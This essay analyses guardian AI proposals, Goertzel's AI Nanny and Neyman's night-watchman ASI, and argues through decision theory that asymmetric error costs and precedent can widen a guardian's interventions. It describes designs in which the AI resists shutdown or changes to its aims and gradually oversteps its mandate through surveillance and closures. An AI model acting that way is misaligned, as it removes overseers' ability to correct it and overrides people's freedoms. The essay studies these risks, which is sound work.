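# Asymmetric error costs and the widening of a guardian AI's interventions

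## Guardian AIs, borderline cases and the argument for expansion

A guardian AI is a very capable AI system whose authority is mostly limited to preventing catastrophes, with other decisions left to people. Writers on superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, have proposed such systems for a period in which a few people might be able to build a pandemic virus, or a government might start a war to stop a rival from getting the most powerful AI first. Nobody has built one, so the literature consists of proposals and objections to them. One objection is that the way a guardian settled doubtful cases would expand its role, even if it did not seek power.

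Suppose a university laboratory studies how a bird flu virus adapts to mammals, which may lead to a vaccine. The guardian's mandate, the original written statement of what it may and must do, requires it to prevent engineered pandemics but contains nothing about vaccine research. The guardian estimates a one in two hundred chance that the lab's published methods will help someone make a virus that spreads between people. This is a borderline case because neither the mandate nor any earlier decision clearly settles it.

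The guardian can make two errors. If it leaves the lab alone and the threat was real, it has missed a catastrophe (a false negative), and millions of people may die. If it closes the lab and there was no threat that justified closing it, it has overreached (a false positive), a vaccine comes late or never, and some researchers lose their livelihoods. The ratio of these two harms determines how probable the threat must be before intervening is the better choice, so even a one in two hundred chance can justify closing the lab if the first harm is large enough relative to the second. People disagree about whether the harms are that unequal, since enough overreach by a very powerful system might also be a catastrophe.

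### The AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made an early and unusually frank proposal for a guardian AI in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He assumes that nobody can halt the advance of technology, which lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage with less money and skill, while human agencies fall behind in monitoring them. He also thinks a limited guardian would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely bring about the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence far surpasses ours and transforms the world. Because he considers a permanent freeze on technology undesirable, he proposes a temporary supervisor, like a nanny who looks after children only until they grow up.

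The system he sketches would be somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people exceed apes. It would have access to online and physical surveillance systems across the world and would control a very large number of robots. It would choose its actions by calculating which best served an explicit set of goals.

The Nanny has seven goals. Three are strong inhibitions against modifying its own goals, against rapidly changing its own intelligence, and against any action with a result that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. The other four are duties. The Nanny must hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It must help to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of things like food, water and housing. It must keep people from developing any technology that would endanger its work on the other goals.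 And it must keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it is misreading its goals.

Abolishing disease and scarcity goes well beyond guarding. It also expands the Nanny's duty to block technologies, because any technology that interferes with its other goals counts as a threat, and the more ambitious those goals are, the more technologies will interfere with them. For example, the Nanny might have to block a new payment system that made food distribution harder to manage.

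The two features that look most like limits are weaker than they appear. The 200-year term is a placeholder, and Goertzel calls the number somewhat arbitrary. He suggests that people might launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries if the hard problems were still unsolved at the end. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), a journal version of the idea, also allows for a Nanny meant to hold off the Singularity forever.

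The inhibition against unpopular acts is a more serious limit, but it depends on what people would think if they knew about an act beforehand, which the Nanny would have to estimate itself. The inhibition also applies to one action at a time. A strong majority might accept the closing of the flu lab, and of the next lab, and still reject the regime that fifty such closings would add up to. A broad reading of an action's "result" could include its contribution to that total, but the wording does not require this reading.

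Goertzel acknowledges that nobody can specify the Nanny's goals precisely. His remedy is the duty of open-mindedness, though he admits that the Nanny might misread that too. He also considers what would happen if someone spotted a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when it was too late to undo it, and replies only "Oops." He finds the Nanny odious, much as he finds government odious, but defends the scheme by asking for a realistic alternative that is less so.

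Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, give the Nanny a narrower job but let it stop work that only seems to lead to a forbidden technology. It would forcibly prevent "any development that seemed to be leading to" the premature creation of highly advanced AGI (artificial general intelligence, able to work across all fields as people do), molecular nanotechnology or radical brain enhancement. They also argue that governments could not ban AGI research, partly because nobody can say where ordinary software stops and AGI begins. They ask at precisely what level of intelligence a regulator would ban a search interface, a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot. A workshop of a dozen experts had tried to devise tests and reached no definite conclusion. A Nanny would be cleverer than a regulator and better at predicting what a given program might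 become, but it would still have to decide how much progress toward AGI is too much, which it couldn't do by prediction alone.

### The night-watchman ASI

Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) proposes a more modest role for a guardian AI. It draws on the night-watchman state, an idea Robert Nozick made famous, in which the government protects people from violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force, and does nothing else. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) would do the same among nations. Neyman imagines it as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China that averts an all-out race, and he assumes that engineers can by then make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend.

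Keeping the peace is the central duty, and he limits it by scale. The night watchman would deal with invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterrorism, but not one-off murders. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the system would warn Russia that the attack would fail, and if the warning didn't work, it would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.

Other duties follow from this one. The system must observe the world closely enough to see threats coming, while intruding as little as possible. It must either prevent training runs that might create rival superintelligences or audit the AIs. It must resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures its creators agreed on in advance. It should also keep improving itself so that it can safely let other AIs become more capable. Neyman thinks it might reasonably earn resources in the world economy to pay for these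 improvements.

The duties so far fit the role of a night watchman, though a large one. He also adds duties that have less to do with violence. The system should stop premature claims to space. For example, if Singapore bought the rights to a large part of the reachable universe and sent probes to colonise it, the night watchman should stop the probes. It should also prevent other kinds of lock-in, such as authoritarian rule that AI makes permanent, and "underhanded negotiation tactics". His example of such tactics is the United States telling Muslim countries that Americans will draw a lot of pictures of Muhammad unless those countries sign a deal.

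That example is easy to condemn, but it offers a guardian little guidance on other cases. It is harder to judge a government that threatens tariffs unless its neighbour signs an agreement, offers aid on terms it knows a desperate country can't refuse, or hints that it will publish a true but embarrassing document. One reader of the post objected that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, because negotiating means using whatever leverage one has. A guardian with such a duty would face borderline cases in everyday diplomacy, most of them nowhere near a catastrophe.

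Preventing violence has doubtful cases too. Another reader asked what the night watchman should do if the Chinese government sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people, or if a state began a genocide against a regional ethnic group and the group tried to secede. A third pointed to propaganda by a superintelligence working for one of the great powers, where legitimate and illegitimate influence are hard to tell apart. A reader who had independently devised a similar scheme called "Guardian AI" thought one could probably add bioweapons to a ban on dangerous AI, but that general peacekeeping made everything much more difficult.

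Neyman expects edge cases and proposes two ways to handle them. The signatories should settle foreseeable disputes beforehand by explicit compromise, even an unattractive one. For example, he thinks China's agreement might, sadly, require an exception for Taiwan. For unforeseen disputes, he suggests a body like a court, which would interpret the rules as American courts interpret statutes. Its members could be humans, AIs, or humans with AI assistance, and he leaves open how to appoint them.

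Alternatively, the system's instructions could tell it how to resolve an ambiguity. For example, it might simulate a named panel of people and do what they would agree on, or work out a fair bargain between the world powers, weighted by their power.

These procedures differ a good deal in how they would affect the growth of a guardian's reach. A court-like body stands outside the guardian and can refuse it. A simulated panel runs inside the guardian, presumably on the guardian's own description of the facts, and a panel told of a one-in-two-hundred chance of millions of deaths may well vote to close the lab. A fair bargain between world powers would weigh what those powers want, and the flu researchers would not be a party to it. None of the procedures specifies how far one ruling should govern the next, though the comparison with courts suggests that earlier rulings would carry some weight.

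### The argument in six steps

A mandate can be broad from the first day, as the duty to police negotiations shows. Mission creep, by contrast, is the gradual growth of a body's tasks beyond its original purpose. A guardian's boundary is the line, at a given time, between the kinds of case in which it intervenes and those it leaves alone. A precedent is an earlier decision that the guardian treats as a reason to decide similar cases the same way. The boundary can move even if the text of the mandate stays the same.

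The argument for expansion then runs as follows.

1. The mandate leaves some cases unsettled.
2. In those cases the guardian judges a missed catastrophe to be far costlier than overreach.
3. So it intervenes in most of them.
4. Each decision becomes a precedent for later cases.
5. Nothing equally strong pushes the boundary back.
6. So the guardian's interventions widen steadily, though it never aims at wider powers.

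In the flu lab example, the guardian closes the lab. A year later a second lab begins similar work on a less dangerous virus, and the guardian puts the risk at one in four hundred. Taken alone, the case might have gone either way, but its resemblance to the flu case favors closing this lab too. The guardian then considers a company that sells both labs their DNA synthesis equipment, a journal that prints their methods, and finally a university course that teaches them. Each case resembles the one before. By the end the guardian is deciding what a university may teach, which nobody who signed the mandate had in mind, even though its only aim throughout was to prevent a pandemic.

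A lean toward intervention is not enough to make a guardian's interventions keep widening. A guardian that closed every lab above a risk of, say, one in a thousand, and left every other lab alone, would intervene far more often than its designers expected, but its boundary would stay fixed. The boundary keeps moving only if past interventions make new ones more likely and any resistance is too weak to stop them. The argument therefore depends mostly on its claims about precedent and the lack of push-back, which have the least written support.

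The argument for expansion also assumes that the builders have succeeded and that the guardian sincerely pursues the purpose they gave it. According to the reference entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that programming a safe Nanny would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems that stand in the way of a fully friendly superintelligence. This is an objection to the claim that a limited guardian is easier to build, and it does not affect the argument for expansion. For the same reason, the argument is not affected by Goertzel's reply to Steve Omohundro, who had argued that advanced AI systems tend to seek resources and power.

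### Who has said what

The six steps are a reconstruction. Most of them appear somewhere in the proposals or in the replies discussed here, but no single proposal or reply sets out the whole argument.

Goertzel concedes that a guardian AI's mandate leaves some cases open, Neyman plans for such cases, and Neyman's readers give examples. The lean toward intervention also appears, though mostly in the choice of words, such as training runs that "might" create a rival or developments that "seemed" to lead somewhere dangerous. Neyman makes security against existential catastrophe the world's first priority for the period, but his definition of that security also requires that the world not forfeit much of the long-term future's value along the way, for instance by locking in a bad system of government. A guardian that followed the whole definition would have to count the gravest kinds of overreach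 as failures of its main task.

The fullest version of the argument comes in an exchange between two readers under Neyman's post. One of them imagines a world in which anybody can learn to make self-replicating weapons cheaply. He reasons that ordinary police may not search without cause because they enforce many laws across many areas of life. Investigators who enforced only a ban on these weapons could justify much broader monitoring, so long as they never leaked what they learned about anything else. He adds that an AI investigator, unlike a human one, could have its memory wiped, leaving only the official report. He recommends this wide licence because the stakes are so high.

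The second reader replies that the claim to be searching only for bioweapons is untrustworthy by default. Even if it is true at first, "once the precedent is there it can be used" for other things, and the temptation to do so is strong. The reader allows that people might be able to develop and use an AI transparently enough to reduce the problem.

The second reader's fear comes close to the argument for expansion, but it involves a different mechanism, diversion, in which somebody builds a power for one purpose and they or someone else is tempted to use it for another. An AI with fixed goals may be less prone to diversion than a police force. Another reader, comparing the night watchman with the United States as world policeman, listed as a possible advantage that an impartial system would not use its surveillance for other ends. The six steps describe honest extension, in which the guardian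 keeps to its purpose but the purpose comes to cover more. Transparency is a good remedy for diversion, because outsiders can see that a search for viruses has become a search for dissidents. It may do less against honest extension, because the guardian could publish its reasons for closing the second lab and they would look much like its reasons for closing the first.

Other readers also warn of global authoritarianism, but expect it to result from corruption, misalignment or the system's permanence rather than from an accumulation of individually reasonable decisions. The last step, in which interventions steadily widen, is mostly an inference from the earlier steps.

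Nobody explicitly claims that the pressure to expand meets no equally strong resistance, and both designs contain parts that might provide it. The Nanny has an inhibition against acts that a strong majority would oppose. The night watchman has a court-like body, and in one variant Neyman splits the system into three parts, where one chooses an action, a second verifies that it is within the mandate, and a third carries it out. Whether such parts would limit expansion depends on whether they give a missed catastrophe the same weight as the guardian does, because a verifier that does so will approve most of the actions it reviews.

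Correction from outside is harder by design. The Nanny has a strong inhibition against changing its goals. The night watchman blocks any attempt to change its aims outside an agreed procedure, which Neyman thinks should require a consensus of the world's major powers. He wants this difficulty to protect against tampering, but it also means that if the boundary had gradually moved outward, a single major power that liked the new position could stop most other governments from restoring the original one.

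## When a small probability of catastrophe justifies intervening

Even a guardian that considers a missed catastrophe far worse than overreach will intervene in most doubtful cases only if the threats are probable enough. A short calculation gives the minimum probability.

### The intervention threshold

Let M be the cost of a missed catastrophe, O the cost of overreach, and p the probability that the threat is real. If the guardian leaves a case alone, it loses M with probability p, so its expected cost (the average over many such cases) is pM. If it intervenes, it loses O whenever there was no threat, which has probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)O. Intervening is the cheaper choice when

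pM > (1 − p)O,

which rearranges to

p > O/(O + M).

The right-hand side is the intervention threshold, the probability above which the guardian intervenes. It depends only on the ratio of M to O. The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and 1% if M is 99 and O is 1.

The guardian put the risk from the flu lab at one in two hundred, so it should close the lab only if a missed pandemic is more than 199 times as bad as a needless closure. For the second lab, whose risk is one in four hundred, the ratio must exceed 399. A guardian that judges a missed pandemic to be 99 times as bad as a needless closure would leave both labs open, even though it weighs the two errors very unequally.

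The third step of the argument follows from the second only with an extra premise, that in most borderline cases the probability of catastrophe is above the threshold for intervening. We can't infer how probable a threat is from the fact that a case is borderline. If the typical borderline case carried a one in a million risk, a guardian that treated a missed catastrophe as a thousand times worse than a needless intervention would leave nearly all of these cases alone.

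Economists use the same rule for decisions such as lending and bail. In *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment*, Babii, Chen and colleagues (2021) give a general version in which the threshold is the net loss from a false positive divided by the sum of the net losses from a false positive and a false negative. The net loss from an error is how much worse it is than the right decision in the same situation. They also let these losses vary with the case, so a bank can apply one threshold to a small loan and another to a large one. A guardian would presumably vary its threshold too. It might close a laboratory at a risk of 1% but require a risk of 20% before shutting down a country's power grid, because shutting down the grid unnecessarily would do more damage.

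As the cost ratio rises, the probability threshold for acting falls quickly at first and then more slowly, as McKay and Efferson (2010) show in *The Subtleties of Error Management*. Raising the ratio from 1 to 9 lowers the threshold from 50% to 10%, while raising it from 99 to 999 only lowers it from 1% to 0.1%. The second drop could still matter more for a guardian, because far more human activities probably carry a one in five hundred risk of something terrible than a one in five risk.

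### How many interventions are needless

Suppose M is 99, O is 1, and the guardian intervenes in a hundred cases that each have a 1% probability of catastrophe. On average, the threat is real in one case, so the other 99 interventions are needless. Their total cost is 99, the same as the cost of the one catastrophe prevented, so at this probability the guardian is indifferent between intervening and not intervening.

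The share of needless interventions is lower across all the guardian's interventions than at the threshold, because many involve a risk well above it. Suppose the guardian intervenes in 100 cases, 80 with a 2% risk, 15 with a 10% risk and five with a 60% risk. About six of the threats will be real, so about 94 interventions will be needless.

The share of needless closures also rises as real threats become rarer. Suppose a test flags 90% of dangerous labs and 5% of harmless ones. If 100 labs in 10,000 are dangerous, the test flags 90 of them along with 495 harmless labs, so about 85% of the closures are needless. If only 10 are dangerous, it flags nine of them and about 500 harmless labs, and the share rises to 98%. If only one is dangerous, a flagged lab has less than a one in five hundred chance of being dangerous. That is below the 1% threshold, so the guardian should ignore the flag and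 look for better evidence.

If this guardian's probabilities are accurate, at most 99% of its interventions should turn out to be needless in the long run. A higher share would suggest that it overestimates threats or that its real cost ratio is above 99.

A very poor record can be consistent with good judgement. McKay and Efferson imagine that George Clooney will approach a woman if there is at least a 1% chance that she is interested. If he knows that exactly 2% of women are interested but can't tell which, he will approach every woman he meets and 98% will turn him down. His beliefs are accurate and he is making the best choice given what he stands to gain and lose, even though his behaviour looks absurd.

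### Snakes, lions and smoke detectors

In signal detection theory, real threats tend to produce stronger signals than harmless situations do, but the two ranges overlap. A decision-maker must choose a cut-off and respond to every signal above it. Lowering the cut-off catches more real threats but causes more false alarms, while raising it does the reverse. Only better evidence, which reduces the overlap, can reduce missed threats and false alarms at the same time.

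The best cut-off depends on the costs and on how common real threats are. The decision-maker should respond when

P(evidence | threat)/P(evidence | no threat) > [P(no threat)/P(threat)] × O/M.

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the evidence fits a threat than a harmless situation. The formula is the earlier threshold in another form, with the evidence on the left and the prior rarity of threats on the right.

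Haselton and Nettle, in *The Paranoid Optimist*, illustrate this with an animal that sees something long and thin in the grass. Sticks are nine times as common as snakes, and jumping away from a stick costs one unit of energy. If failing to avoid a snake also costs one unit, the animal should jump only when the evidence fits a snake at least nine times better than a stick. If failing to avoid a snake costs 50 units, the animal should jump even when the evidence fits a stick more than five times better than a snake. Because sticks are also more common, the chance of a snake at the threshold for jumping is only 1/51, or about 2%, which is what the first formula gives for a cost ratio of 50.

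Randolph Nesse, who studies evolution and medicine, uses similar reasoning in *The smoke detector principle* (2018) to explain why the body's defences so often seem excessive. He compares panic, pain, vomiting and cough to a smoke alarm that goes off when there is no fire. People tolerate false alarms because the nuisance is small and an undetected fire could kill them.

In his worked example, an animal hears a noise that a lion may have made. Running away burns 100 calories, and a lion attack does harm equal to losing 10,000. The animal burns the 100 calories whether or not there is a lion, while the expected loss from staying is 10,000 calories multiplied by the probability of a lion. It should run whenever that probability exceeds 100/10,000, or 1%.

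Nesse's formula is written differently from O/(O + M) but gives the same threshold. If there is a lion, an animal that stays loses 10,000 calories instead of the 100 it would have burned by running, so the net loss from a miss is 9,900. With M at 9,900 and O at 100, the threshold is again 1%. The same applies to the guardian, because closing the flu lab delays the vaccine even if the threat is real. M should therefore measure how much worse the pandemic is than a justified closure.

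Nesse concludes that 99% of the animal's responses will be false alarms, but this figure is exact only for noises right at the threshold. A longer article, *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, includes this qualification. In its example, an animal loses 300 kilocalories by fleeing and 300,000 if attacked, and 999 of 1,000 flights "at this response threshold" are false alarms.

The longer article also covers defences that only reduce the harm. The animal should then compare the calories it burns by running with the calories that running saves. If running saves only half of the 10,000 calories on average, the threshold doubles to 2%. Closing a lab would prevent little harm if the same work could continue in another country, so a guardian should require a much higher probability of catastrophe before closing it.

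Nesse warns doctors about a "clinician's illusion". Because blocking a cough or a fever usually does no harm, doctors may come to see the defence as the problem, until a patient who needed to cough is given codeine and develops pneumonia. People overseeing a guardian could make the same mistake if they judged it by its false alarms alone. They could also make the opposite mistake and excuse any number of false alarms as necessary for safety, although the principle justifies only those raised when the probability of catastrophe was above the threshold.

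### Cautious actions and inflated beliefs

People who say a system errs on the side of caution may mean that it has a low threshold for acting, that it overestimates the threat, or that it has a rule for breaking ties, and these have different effects.

A guardian with a low threshold may correctly estimate the risk from the flu lab at one in two hundred, and close the lab because it considers a pandemic more than 199 times worse than a needless closure. A guardian with an inflated belief estimates one in two hundred when its evidence supports only one in two thousand. A tie-break rule applies when the two expected costs are equal. The formula that Babii and colleagues use settles ties in favour of acting, but this doesn't affect the average cost, and ties hardly ever occur.

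A tie-break rule matters more if the guardian treats a wide range of cases as ties. Suppose it has a rule to intervene when unsure, and it can't tell whether a lab's risk of causing a catastrophe is one in fifty or one in five thousand. It may then close labs that it would have left open if it had relied on its best single estimate.

A guardian could also count the same worry twice, by lowering its threshold for intervening and then inflating its probability estimates. If its threshold is 1% and it inflates its estimates tenfold, it will intervene whenever the true probability of catastrophe exceeds 0.1%. It will then act as though a missed catastrophe were 999 times as bad as overreach, although its stated ratio is 99.

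Haselton and Buss (2000) proposed in *Error Management Theory* that natural selection biases people's judgement wherever one kind of error regularly did more harm than the other in the evolutionary past. Such a bias can increase the number of errors while reducing the total harm they do. It need not favour action. Scientists, for example, usually consider a false discovery worse than a missed one, so they require strong evidence before announcing one.

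Haselton and Buss predicted that women would underestimate men's willingness to commit, because trusting an unreliable partner once did more harm than doubting a reliable one. They asked 217 undergraduates to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much men avoid commitment. Women's ratings averaged 4.52 and men's averaged 3.96. The result fits the prediction, though men's opinion of other men is an imperfect measure of how willing men actually are to commit.

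McKay and Efferson objected that the theory was unclear about what is biased. If the theory is only that people act cautiously when one error is more harmful than the other, it repeats expected utility theory, which recommends choosing the action with the best average outcome. People with accurate beliefs and a low threshold for taking precautions would behave the same way. They criticised Haselton and Nettle in particular for defining a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if" something were true, which makes a cautious act look like a mistaken belief.

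People tend to hear approaching sounds as arriving sooner than they do, and error management theorists explain this bias by the danger of preparing too late. McKay and Efferson reply that an accurate estimate would be better, since the listener could still decide to move early. In their view, distorted beliefs are an advantage only if some constraint prevents accurate ones, for instance if the brain circuits needed for them require too many resources.

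Defenders of the theory think such constraints are common. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues suggest in *The evolution of error* that a biased belief may take fewer resources or less time than a careful calculation, or may be easier for evolution to build from existing mental mechanisms. Evolution might also settle on a biased belief because every small change from it makes things worse, even if a larger change would produce a better design.

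A later study gave more support to biased actions than to biased beliefs. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) combined a mathematical model with an experiment. When one error had worse consequences than the other, participants made the worse error less often and the milder one more often. A cue meant to bias them towards seeing intentional agents behind events had no detectable effect on their choices. One ineffective cue doesn't show that the bias is absent, but in the model too, unequal consequences lowered the level of belief needed for action, however people had formed their beliefs.

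The argument for expanding the AI's interventions therefore does not depend on biased beliefs. Such beliefs might be useful to an animal because of constraints such as a small brain and little time, but these seem less pressing for a very capable AI.

People overseeing a guardian would still want to know which kind of caution it had, but they couldn't work this out from its actions alone, such as a list of the labs it had closed. McKay and Efferson show that the same cautious behaviour can result from a stronger belief in the threat, a higher estimate of the cost ratio, greater confidence that the costs are unequal at all, or countless combinations of these. If the overseers could also see the guardian's probability estimates, they could check them against the evidence and argue about the costs separately.

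### When the cost of a catastrophe has no limit

As M grows, O/(O + M) approaches zero. McKay and Efferson note that the belief needed for action can be arbitrarily weak if the asymmetry is large enough. If M is infinite, any probability above zero gives an infinite expected cost, so every case qualifies for intervention. The guardian would then have to close the flu lab, the university course and the company that prints the textbooks, because it can't rule out any of them contributing to a pandemic.

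The reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that people should believe in God because they give up little and may gain an infinite reward. Nesse calls the smoke detector principle "really just a restatement" of it. But the stake in Pascal's wager is infinite, so someone who accepts it can't ignore any chance, however small. The harm from a lion attack, measured in calories, is finite, so the animal can ignore a noise with a one in a hundred thousand chance of being a lion.

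A mandate that required the guardian to prevent catastrophes before it considered anything else would have much the same effect as one that treated catastrophe as infinitely bad. Under either mandate, no amount of ordinary harm could outweigh a slight reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

An infinite M also makes the calculation useless. Closing the flu lab might itself cause a catastrophe, because a natural pandemic could arrive before the vaccine. If the probability of that is also above zero, both choices have an infinite expected loss and the formula can't rank them. A guardian would then have no reason to prefer closing the lab, though it might still do so if it counted only the catastrophes named in its mandate.

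One reply is that error costs are bounded. Babii and colleagues assume bounded losses, and a pandemic can't kill more people than are alive. This makes the threshold positive, but it may still be extremely low. Suppose a pandemic could kill eight billion people and a needless closure would cause 80 deaths by delaying a vaccine. The first toll is a hundred million times the second, so the guardian should close the lab if the risk exceeds about one in a hundred million. If it also counts future generations who would never be born, the threshold falls further. A limit on M restrains the guardian only if the limit is fairly low or O is also large, and whether to assign overreach a much higher cost is a separate question.

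Another reply is to set a minimum probability, for example one in a million, below which the guardian ignores a threat whatever its size. The guardian then uses the minimum or the calculated threshold, whichever is higher. This works even if M is infinite, but small risks can add up. If ten thousand labs each carry an independent one-in-two-million risk, the guardian will ignore every one of them, although together they have about a one-in-two-hundred chance of causing a catastrophe. It could assess the labs as a group, but then the size of the group would determine whether it intervened. A guardian free to choose its groups could raise almost any risk above the minimum by making the group large enough.

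A standard of evidence restricts how the guardian arrives at its estimate. The guardian might have to identify a specific way the lab's work could cause a pandemic and support it with experiments that others could check. An estimate of one in two hundred would then count if it were based on tests in animals, but not if it were based on general ignorance.

There is a good statistical reason for such a standard of evidence. Suppose the guardian reviews ten thousand labs that each carry a one in a million risk, but mistakenly estimates the risk at one in fifty for a hundred of them. If it closes every lab whose estimated risk is above 1%, it will close exactly those hundred. The rarer real threats are, the more likely an alarming estimate is to come from an error in the method. A standard of evidence would catch many of these errors, but it would also delay action against new kinds of threat.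 There is little evidence of these at first, and they may be the threats people most want a guardian for.

A minimum probability and a standard of evidence thus both restrain the guardian by accepting some risk of catastrophe. A bound on M doesn't explicitly accept that risk, but with realistic numbers it may leave the threshold for intervening so low that almost any biological research meets it.

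### Fixed costs and a fixed threshold

The calculation so far treats each decision as isolated. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, show that a series of decisions can give a different result if each one affects the next. They model an animal that uses one unit of energy in each period and gains two if it feeds. It dies if it runs out of energy or feeds while a predator is present, and it must store ten units before it can reproduce.

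In the model, raising the chance of danger in each period from 5% to 20% made it best for the animal to flee less readily, whereas the standard theory predicts that more predators should make it flee more readily. Each flight leaves the animal hungrier, so it must feed later in the same dangerous surroundings. When the model also included a risk of death that the animal couldn't influence, more predators made it warier up to a point and then bolder.

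The reversal occurs only if fleeing uses up the animal's energy; otherwise, the standard result holds. A guardian that used up money or public tolerance with each intervention might likewise need to save them for the worst threats, and its threshold for intervening would rise as they ran low. A guardian that could intervene indefinitely without depleting any resource would not have this reason to hold back.

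If the costs stay fixed, so does the threshold. A guardian with M at 99 and O at 1 uses a threshold of 1% in its first case and in its ten-thousandth. It may close more labs each year because there are more labs, or because new techniques make the work more dangerous, but it still intervenes at the same level of risk. The threshold formula doesn't make earlier interventions affect how the guardian estimates later risks or weighs the two errors, so unequal costs alone make it favor intervening but don't make it more willing to intervene over time.

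## Whether missed catastrophes are worse than overreach or only easier to see

In the second step of the argument, the guardian judges a missed catastrophe to be far worse than overreach. It might be right, or it might think so only because people notice missed catastrophes and rarely notice overreach. Better records could correct a false impression, but if missed catastrophes really are that much worse, even a well-informed guardian will lean toward intervening.

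### Mistakes that people can undo

The simplest reason to think a missed catastrophe is worse than overreach is that extinction is permanent, while most interference is reversible. If the guardian closes the flu lab needlessly and finds out two years later, it can reopen the lab with the loss of roughly two years of research. If it leaves the lab open and a pandemic kills everyone, nobody is left to correct the mistake.

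Undoing a mistake rarely restores everything. If the mistake delayed a vaccine, for example, some people may have died waiting for it. Someone must also discover the guardian's mistake and have the power to correct it, and neither is certain.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) describes a case where a great deal of interference might be worth accepting. He imagines a discovery that lets almost anyone destroy a city with common materials. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do it even if they were certain to be caught. Threats of punishment would not stop these people, so states would have to catch them while they were preparing.

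In one version of this preventive policing, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck that contains cameras and microphones. AI systems analyse the recordings and pass anything suspicious to a human officer. Bostrom calculates that the scheme would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of the world's economic output.

A cruder version would jail anyone who seems to have more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city, even if the indicators are unreliable. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing "a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter". By the threshold formula, this policy makes sense if missing a plotter is more than 100 times as bad as jailing an innocent person, which is hard to deny when the plotter would destroy a city.

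Bostrom also mentions milder measures, such as making only suspects wear tags or barring them from the equipment they would need. These make each mistake less harmful, but the formula then justifies applying them to people who are much less likely to be plotters.

### When overreach is also permanent

Bostrom acknowledges that institutions with such powers could themselves cause a permanent disaster. Better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority control how everyone lives. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. Even a surveillance system built for emergencies and left switched off would risk what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

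Bostrom suggests designing the system so that several independent parties must approve its use. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a crisis. But he doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh the risks. He claims only that the possibility of such a discovery is one reason to strengthen policing and global government, and that this reason grows stronger as the discovery becomes more likely. A commenter made this point in a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay criticising Bostrom, and added that Bostrom would agree that totalitarianism is an astronomical risk. The essay's author conceded that Bostrom gives no overall verdict but still thought the narrower claim wrong.

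One reader of Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* called a global body with a monopoly on violence "an existential risk all on its own". This reader preferred to speed up defensive technology, but was open to several watchmen with separate jurisdictions, so that people could move away from one they disliked. Another reader thought that giving all power to a single machine would already be a form of mass disempowerment, however good its aims. Neyman thinks the watchman can avoid locking in the future because its role is so limited. The argument for expansion challenges this view, because the role would not stay limited if it widened case by case.

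These objections can be added to the calculation. Let q be the amount by which one intervention raises the chance of a permanent tyranny, and suppose that the tyranny would be as bad as the catastrophe, with a cost of M. The guardian takes this risk whether or not the threat is real. If the other harms of intervening are small by comparison, it should intervene only when

pM > qM, or p > q.

If the catastrophe and the tyranny are equally bad, their magnitude M cancels out, and the guardian should intervene when the catastrophe it might prevent is more likely than the tyranny it might help to cause (p > q). Making both a thousand times worse would not lower this threshold. If the tyranny were only a tenth as bad as the catastrophe, the guardian should intervene when p > q/10.

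For a single laboratory, q is probably tiny. Closing the flu lab might raise the chance of a permanent tyranny by one in ten million, far less than the one in two hundred chance that the lab's methods lead to a pandemic. Most of the danger that Bostrom and Neyman's readers describe comes from having such a powerful system at all, and a guardian that already exists can't remove that danger by leaving one lab open. So although the possibility of tyranny is a strong reason not to build a guardian, it gives an existing guardian only a weak reason to spare any particular lab. That reason becomes stronger if many small interventions can add up to a tyranny.

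### Precautions that create other risks

Overreach can also cause more ordinary harms. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) criticises the strong form of the principle. This form requires regulation whenever an activity might endanger health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. He argues that it gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. A ban on nuclear power might lead a country to burn more coal, which creates health risks and warms the climate. Ground-level ozone harms health but may also reduce skin cancer and cataracts, so the principle requires governments both to regulate it and to leave it alone.

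The benefits of a precaution may also be very uncertain. Sunstein describes a proposed American limit on arsenic in drinking water that would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as five lives a year or more than a hundred. He adds that large expenditures can themselves harm people's health.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They care more about losing what they have than about missing a benefit, and they are too ready to assume that nature is benign. They also focus on dangers that come easily to mind, and on one problem at a time. A guardian might not share these habits, but a mandate to prevent engineered pandemics that doesn't mention vaccines could still lead it to overlook some risks.

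Sunstein supports caution in some cases. He thinks a one in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves very serious attention. He suggests that weak evidence of harm might justify only further research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence controls. A guardian that followed this advice would often inspect a lab before deciding whether to close it.

Another legal scholar, Adrian Vermeule, applies similar reasoning to constitutions in *Optimizing Constitutionalism*. He discusses rules meant to prevent governments from abusing their power, such as the ban on peacetime armies that some Americans wanted in the 1780s. Alexander Hamilton replied that a ban would expose the country's property and liberty to foreign invaders, who could destroy liberty as surely as a despot at home.

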